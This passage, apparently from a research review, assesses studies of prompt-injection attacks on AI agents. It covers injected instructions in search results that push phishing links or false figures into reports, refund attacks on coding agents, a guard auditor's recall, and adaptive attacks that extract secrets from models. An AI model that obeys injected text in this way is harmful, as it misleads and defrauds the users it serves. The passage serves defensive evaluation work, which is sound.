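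The jump from about 1% to nearly 20% is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different tests. The adaptive test used InjecAgent, which mostly measures whether a model follows an injected instruction in a single step, so it doesn't show how often the attacker would succeed over a whole task. Still, an attacker who can retry needs few attempts even at a 10% success rate.

Wang and colleagues report that the trained agents remained competitive at ordinary tasks. One of their summary scores adds the share of user tasks completed under attack to the share of attacks resisted. It has the same weakness as the combined score in *EvoSafeHarness*, because an agent that does nothing scores as well as one that completes every task and obeys every attacker.

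#### An attacker who adapts to the agent but not to the guard

Liu and colleagues tested PAA with refund attacks that were adaptive in a limited sense. They gave their attack generator a complete normal run of the task and let it learn from failed attempts, so the attacks were well suited to Claude Code and Codex, the agents under attack. But they finalized each attack before the next run began.

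The researchers chose the attacks before running any auditor, so the attacks were not tuned against PAA and its 86% recall is a static result. In a replay of the recorded runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the first action that PAA blocked was part of the attack in 87.5% of the attacked Claude Code runs and 88.7% of the Codex runs. In the others, PAA either blocked a different action first or blocked nothing. An attacker who had practised against PAA would presumably lower these figures, but nobody knows by how much.

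### NVIDIA's tests inside a research assistant

Most of these studies record only whether an attack ultimately succeeded. Ghosh and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, also measured what happened at intermediate steps. They tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches the web and a user's documents, summarises the sources, refines the summary with further searches, and formats a report. The steps run in a fixed order, so the researchers could measure at the same points in every run.

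They inserted attacks into either the user's request or the text returned by a search. A judge model or a simple text comparison then scored the output of three later steps from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success). They tested 22 scenarios, such as making the report include a phishing link or false financial figures, with 21 attacks each. Running every attack five times gave 2,310 runs and 6,930 scores.

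| Where the attack entered | Average score after the first summary | Average score in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks in search results grew weaker as the assistant rewrote the report, even though no step was designed to remove them. The paper reports that the last two steps reduced risk by 68% and 65%, but those reductions would leave a score of about 0.04. The published scores fit if 68% of the risk remained after the first of these steps and 65% of that remained after the second. Attacks in the user's request did not grow weaker, probably because every later step treats the request as the task. A developer who looked only at the final report would miss this difference and might put a filter where the workflow already weakens attacks.

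The researchers inserted hostile text after the search had finished, so the test doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to get a page retrieved. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of everyday risk, but the test isolates how the later steps respond. The assistant's tools could only search, so any harm was limited to what appeared in the report.

The averages hid some complete failures, and at least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. The researchers then added a rule to the final step's prompt against including links or text unrelated to the topic. In the scenarios this rule targeted, the average score fell by about half, but the worst score stayed at 1.0 in every one, so the lower average doesn't protect against an attacker who can find the worst case.

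A second experiment, an ablation on a product that NVIDIA has released, used 2,200 requests for harmful content disguised as scientific topics. Adding prompt rules and a small guard model, Qwen3Guard-0.6B, cut attack success from 24.0% to 3.7%, or from about 528 requests to 81. The experiment added both defences at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers also describe no attempt to tune the requests to get past the defences.

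The scores also depend on imperfect judges. In the first experiment, the judge model matched people's scores exactly on 76.8% of 99 reports, and to within half a point on 98%. In the second, the three candidate judges agreed only 66% of the time. Choosing a different judge changed the attack success rate without defences from 24% to 21%, a much smaller change than the defences produced.

NVIDIA published the full records of 10,796 runs, so other researchers can rescore them. Only 400 of them were harmless runs. Ghosh and colleagues report that task completion fell only slightly in the second experiment, but they did not measure usefulness in the first, where a rule against unrelated links could easily remove a reference the user wanted.

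### What developers' own figures can show

AI companies publish similar comparisons in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Some system cards report how often prompt injections succeed with the company's safeguards on and off. Only the company can run this ablation, because no one else can switch the safeguards off. Since it removes all the safeguards at once, it can show that they help against the tested attacks, but not which safeguard was responsible.

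The number of attempts allowed and the setting can change the attack success rate as much as the safeguards do. The success rate for a single attempt isn't comparable with the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. A coding agent mostly reads files and error messages, while a browser agent reads pages that anyone can write, so a low rate in one setting doesn't imply a low rate in the other. The rate also depends on whether the company's own staff or an outside team wrote the attacks, and whether that team could keep revising them after seeing how the safeguards responded.

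Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and their 2026 successor, which uses a cascade, address a different threat from prompt injection. They screen conversations for harmful requests, such as help with making weapons. The passport scam would pass such a check, because sending an email with an attachment isn't harmful in that sense. Good results for these classifiers therefore don't show that they protect against prompt injection.

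Outsiders have tested commercial products, but their tests answer narrower questions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* ran an adaptive attacker against Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings on. All three models revealed every secret. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, and Claude took longer. Putting a password in a model's instructions is therefore risky, but the test didn't measure harmful tool calls.

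Liu and colleagues, from universities and a public research institute, tested harmful actions. Their 479 successful attacks on Claude Code and Codex covered eight kinds of work and six places where an attacker could plant text. They searched for attacks that worked and kept only those, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed.

Neither study could compare a company's product with and without its internal safeguards, because customers usually can't turn those off. To show how much the safeguards add to the model's own resistance to attack, a company would have to give outside testers both versions, let them tune their attacks against each, and publish the share of ordinary tasks that each version completed.
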